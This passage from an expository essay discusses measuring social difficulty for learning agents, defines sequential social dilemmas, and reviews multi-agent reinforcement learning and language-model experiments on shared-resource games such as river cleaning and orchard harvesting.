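A test of what each learner can do alone would rank the two equally, as in Vygotsky's example of the two children, but the program here can detect that only the first is ready to learn this way.

DeepMind's program gives much cruder help than a person does. Unlike the tutor with the wooden blocks, it makes the task itself harder, and its expert disappears at random moments, whether or not the agent is lost. The expert also never checks whether the agent is following. The tutor could respond to a single misplaced block, but the program responds only to averages over many episodes.

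A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent that has learned nothing from the expert and one that has outgrown the expert both score near 0. A tutor would give a child in the first situation more help and a child in the second a harder puzzle. A program following the rule above would make the world easier in both cases, so the rule works only if the worlds keep getting harder before the agent becomes independent of the expert.

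### What a social score would have to track

DeepMind's score works because the expert has no stake in what the agent does. The agent can't annoy or cheat it, and the expert gains nothing from helping. In a dispute between siblings, a program would have to record what each child gets separately, since a total of 6 could mean 3 each or everything for one of them. It would also need to know what the learner could achieve by persuading this particular partner. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish a hare hunter who would refuse an invitation to cooperate from one who is waiting for it.

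The program would also have to separate social difficulty from physical difficulty, such as getting through corridors. It can do this by removing the partner if the task still makes sense without him, as it does with the spheres. Nobody can share a toy alone, so for that task the program could use the rough test from the first section and swap in a partner who is equally skilful but has different wishes or knowledge. If the learner then does much worse, the first partner's wishes or knowledge mattered to the learner's success.

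All of this takes a lot of extra play. With three possible partners, each in a frozen and a learning version, every level already needs six sets of games. The designer still has to decide how to weigh the sister's gain against her brother's, because the results don't determine that and people disagree about it.

Researchers could also grade situations without scoring each one. They could test a large population of agents in Melting Pot and record which situations each agent copes with, as Wellman and Liu did with children's mental-state tasks. If nearly every agent that copes with a defector also copes with a cooperator, but not the reverse, the defector ranks as harder. The results from Beijing and Tehran suggest that the ranking might depend on how the agents were trained.

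## Does solving one social problem lead to a harder one?

Even with a perfect measure of social difficulty, a designer would still have to create the next situation unless the learners created it themselves. Leibo and colleagues expected the learners to do this. Their "no free lunch" argument is that a rule that ends one dilemma creates another, because someone has to enforce the rule and everyone would rather leave that to someone else. Since 2017, researchers have put learning agents, and more recently language models, into games where they share a river or an orchard. These games provide some evidence about what happens after the first problem is solved.

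### When a game counts as a social dilemma

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, start from four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

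The third condition means that taking turns exploiting each other is worse than cooperating throughout. Players may defect out of greed if T > R and out of fear if P > S. The quarrel over the toy, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, involves both motives, while Stag Hunt involves only fear.

In a simulated world, no single action means "defect", so researchers have to estimate the payoffs from behaviour. In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can temporarily remove the other by hitting it with a beam. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer. The researchers classed policies trained under those conditions as defecting and less aggressive policies trained with plentiful apples as cooperating. They then had the policies play each other, and the resulting payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma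 if payoffs estimated this way meet the four conditions for a social dilemma.

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so later studies use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Let C(x) be the average return of a cooperator when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) the average return of a defector in the same company. The diagram plots both against x. With N players, the game is a sequential social dilemma if

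C(N−1) > D(0) and C(N−1) > C(0),

and if D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), when x is large (greed), or both.

Suppose five people share a kitchen. When one of them cleans it, each of the five gains 2 from having a nicer kitchen, but the person who cleaned also loses 3.

| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from cleaning, C(x) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Return from not cleaning, D(x) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

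Each person gets 1 more by not cleaning, whatever the others do, so nobody cleans and everyone gets 0. If all five cleaned, each would get 7.

Now suppose one of them can make a lazy housemate clean by imposing a fine. Everybody then gains 2. If whoever imposes the fine loses 3 by doing so, nobody will do it. If the loss is 1, anyone would gain by imposing the fine, but would gain more if somebody else did. This is a small example of the second-order problem. To tell whether learning agents have solved it, we need to know which agents bear the loss from enforcement and why.

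### Depletion, then fighting

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained twelve agents in an orchard where apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance of producing an apple at each step if more than four apples were close by, and a 1% chance if there were one or two. If there were none, the spot stayed bare for the rest of the game. Agents could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, but a hit did not directly change any agent's reward.

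For about the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy, and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became so good at finding apples that they stripped it about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. The harvest recovered from about game 1,500, because agents had learned that removing a rival with a beam left more apples for them. They first fought when apples were scarce and later when there were plenty. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level, since fewer agents were picking at any moment. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard.

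Fighting also led to exclusion. When only one agent had a beam, it guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who stripped the rest of the map. When every agent had a beam but the map contained walled areas with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the reward for a long time. On a map where one area was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

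This is the closest these experiments come to escalation. Overharvesting led to fighting, and fighting led to a division between owners and outsiders, although the designers had supplied only the beam, the map and the regrowth rule. The usual second-order problem did not arise, because an agent that guards a territory keeps the apples. The new dilemma was too much fighting, which the agents did not solve. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it.

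### Agents that dislike inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave groups of five agents a beam that imposed a fine, costing the sender 1 and the target 50. One game used a similar orchard. In the other, apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a river. Ordinary self-interested agents failed to find good outcomes in either game, so the researchers added a dislike of inequality to the agents' rewards. In its simplest form, agent i's total reward is

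U_i = r_i − (α/(N−1)) Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N−1)) Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where r_i is what the agent earned from the game and the sums run over the other players. The α term works roughly like envy and the β term like guilt. Since players eat apples at different times, the training version compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

In the river game, groups of five agents that felt guilt settled into having two of them consistently do the cleaning. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the guilt, so guilt seems to help by giving free-riders an immediate reason to stop. Most of the group also had to feel guilt, because selfish agents could exploit those that did.

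In the orchard, a single envious agent was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the others for overharvesting. To see why it would do this, suppose α is 5 and the agent feels no guilt. It is 10 behind one neighbour and level with the other three, so envy lowers its reward by 5/4 × 10 = 12.5. If it fines that neighbour, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind each of the other three, for a total loss of 1 + 5/4 × 3 = 4.75. Fining therefore leaves it 7.75 better off, even before counting any apples that the fine saves.

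The second-order problem arises here because one agent bears the burden of fining while all five benefit from the orchard. The designers solved it by giving that agent a reward that made fining worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues later described this policing as an emergent institution. That is partly right, because the agent had to learn whom to fine and when, but the designers supplied its motive. Fines also used up a large part of the harvest's value. In the river game, envy did not help, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether agents could evolve a dislike of inequality. That missing step also separates the developmental view from the autocurriculum view.

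### Practising on pointless rules

A group can also struggle to learn enforcement at all. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents forage among berries of 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, and from then on each berry was worth 1 instead of 4. This delay made it hard for agents to work out which berry had poisoned them.

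Some groups had a taboo against the poisonous berry. An agent that ate it was marked with a different colour that the other agents could see. Hitting any agent with a beam reduced the sender's reward by 20 and the target's by 35, but hitting a marked agent also earned the sender 35, for a net gain of 15. Other groups had this taboo and a "silly rule", the researchers' term for a second taboo against a harmless berry.

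The taboo on poison helped the agents. Adding the silly rule made them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and these groups did better in the middle stages of training. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general. The second taboo probably helps because it gives everyone more violations to learn from. Agents have no reason to avoid a forbidden berry until others punish reliably, and the others can't do that until they have learned to aim.

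This is a sequence of social skills, each depending on the one before. But learning one rule made the other easier to enforce, which is useful in a curriculum and is the opposite of one dilemma leading to a harder one. The designers, who also chose the rules and programmed the marks, rewarded every justified punishment, so no second-order problem arose. The three-year-olds who protested when somebody broke the rules of a game received no such reward. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that small-scale human societies disapprove of people who fail to do their share of punishing, but in Köster's game, never punishing anybody did not change an agent's colour.

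### Hidden rules for the river and the orchard

The newest evidence comes from language models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) generates new versions of the river and orchard games, whose earlier forms appear in Melting Pot. Each version has its own map and hidden rules, and five agents play it for five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents can't talk to each other or see each other's scores. Each agent keeps three things from one trial to the next: a record of the rules it has found, a summary of what it did and saw the others do, and a short list of lessons it has written for itself.

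In the river game, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two of four basic tools in the right order. Of the 16 possible ordered pairs, counting repeats, seven do something. Five clear pale waste of one particular colour, and the other two turn dark waste medium or medium waste pale. The number of ways to assign seven effects to 16 pairs is

16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600.

In the orchard, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. For each colour, the program randomly ranks the stages by reward and, separately, by how fast they let the tree regrow. Each ranking has six possible orders, so there are (6 × 6)^5 = 60,466,176 rule sets.

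Guo and colleagues first checked that these games were social dilemmas by telling copies of GPT-6-Luna to care either about the group or only about themselves. In the orchard, the selfish copies earned more no matter how many of the others cooperated. In the river game, players could gain by exploiting cooperators ("greed"), but not by being selfish when everyone else was ("fear"). A lone cooperator earned more than a member of an entirely selfish group, because there were no apples unless someone cleaned the river.

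They then tested eight models, each in teams of five copies. In the river game, nearly every team improved between the first and second trials, mostly because its members had found useful tools and no longer had to experiment. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in both games, ate their first apple at around step 157 in the first trial and step 47 in later ones. For several other models, returns peaked in the second trial and then declined.

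The decline had a social cause. To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculate the effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σ_i s_i²,

where s_i is agent i's share of the work. If all five do the same amount, the result is 5. If one does 60% and two others do 20% each, it is about 2.3. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest, which was still learning to use the tools.

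Fewer cleaners can also mean a sensible division of labour, so the total amount of cleaning matters too. Teams of Claude and Gemma 4 kept cleaning nearly as much as before, and their returns stayed steady or rose. With four other models, including both GPT-6 models, teams cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while a teammate cleared 49 patches of waste and ate none.

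In the orchard, every team ate the last apple before the trial was over. Knowing the rules was not enough to prevent this.

| Model | Payoffs known after five trials | Apples eaten at their best-paying stage | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
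| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

DeepSeek's agents knew as many of the payoffs as Claude's but ate more than half of their apples too early. Waiting for an apple to reach its best stage is risky when a neighbour may take it first. Claude's teams learned to leave some apples so that others would grow, and their orchards lasted longest in the second trial. But from the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents decided that holding back wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model and had the same reason to hold back, but the agents had no way to promise each other that they would.

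### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In the river game, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The models that cleaned the least gained the most, while Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies.

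In the orchard, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. Its return fell to about the other models' level, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did in those models' own teams.

The difference fits the Schelling diagrams. A player may do best by cleaning the river if nobody else will, so Claude's cleaning was not necessarily generous. In the orchard, a player who is alone in leaving apples on the trees leaves them for the other four. Orchard agents could use a beam to send a rival away and freeze it for 12 steps, but aiming took time and earned nothing. In one of the published notes, Claude's agent records that it had hit the worst offender once or twice without stopping it. The orchard agents did face a second-order problem without a bounty or built-in envy, and this attempt to solve it failed.

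These results come from only three rule sets per game, and Guo and colleagues tested the models without training them. The results therefore show what the models could work out in five trials, not what agents might learn over millions of games. The rule sets also differ almost entirely in physical details. A new rule set changes which tool clears purple waste, but the temptation to leave the work to others stays the same. Still, the agents had conflicting interests and could remember the same partners from one trial to the next. Neither the first XLand nor AdA's two-player training combined these two features.

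### Reputation, mediators and contracts

The agents in *OpenSocialJax* also lacked several means that people use to keep cooperation going. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues examine four of these with language models:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round but can see how those partners behaved earlier.
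- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance what it would do in every case.
- **Contracts:** players commit themselves to sharing part of what they gain when another player makes the costly, cooperative choice.

Repetition supports rational cooperation only if the players don't know when it will end. The agents in *OpenSocialJax* knew that there would be five trials. In the last one, a purely selfish agent has no reason to hold back, because there is no future cooperation to lose. If everyone expects that, a selfish agent has no reason to hold back in the fourth trial either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier trial. The published notes contain complaints about greedy rivals but not this argument. Still, a fixed ending makes the test harsher than family life.

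A contract could solve the quarrel over the toy. Suppose each child promises to hand over half of whatever they gain from a sibling who shares. Sharing then becomes the best response whatever the other child does. If the other child shares, sharing still brings 3 because the two transfers cancel out, while grabbing brings 4 but leaves only 2 after the transfer. If the other child grabs, sharing now brings 2 instead of 0, while grabbing back brings 1.

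So in principle the orchard didn't have to collapse, but somebody has to make the child hand over the 2. If a program transfers the payoffs automatically, the designers have again solved the second-order problem. *CoopEval* does give the models one task that the learning agents never had, which is to agree on a rule themselves. Each model proposes a mediator or a contract, then votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable, and the votes decide which one the group uses.

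### Escalation, cycling or collapse

The shared-resource experiments contain one short escalation and several collapses. Perolat's agents went from depleting the resource to fighting and excluding each other, and did not move beyond that. The agents with built-in envy or a bounty kept enforcing their rules because the designers had made enforcement worthwhile for them. The language models, which had neither, exhausted every orchard, and most of their teams came to rely on fewer cleaners. No experiment clearly shows cycling. Claude's orchards lasted longer at first and then less long, but five trials are too few to show whether restraint would have returned.

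This supports the first half of the "no free lunch" argument, since solving one dilemma often left somebody with an unwelcome burden. The second half, that learners will deal with that burden and move on to a harder problem, has much less support. Where enforcement worked best, the next problem was arguably smaller, because one envious agent could protect an orchard for five.
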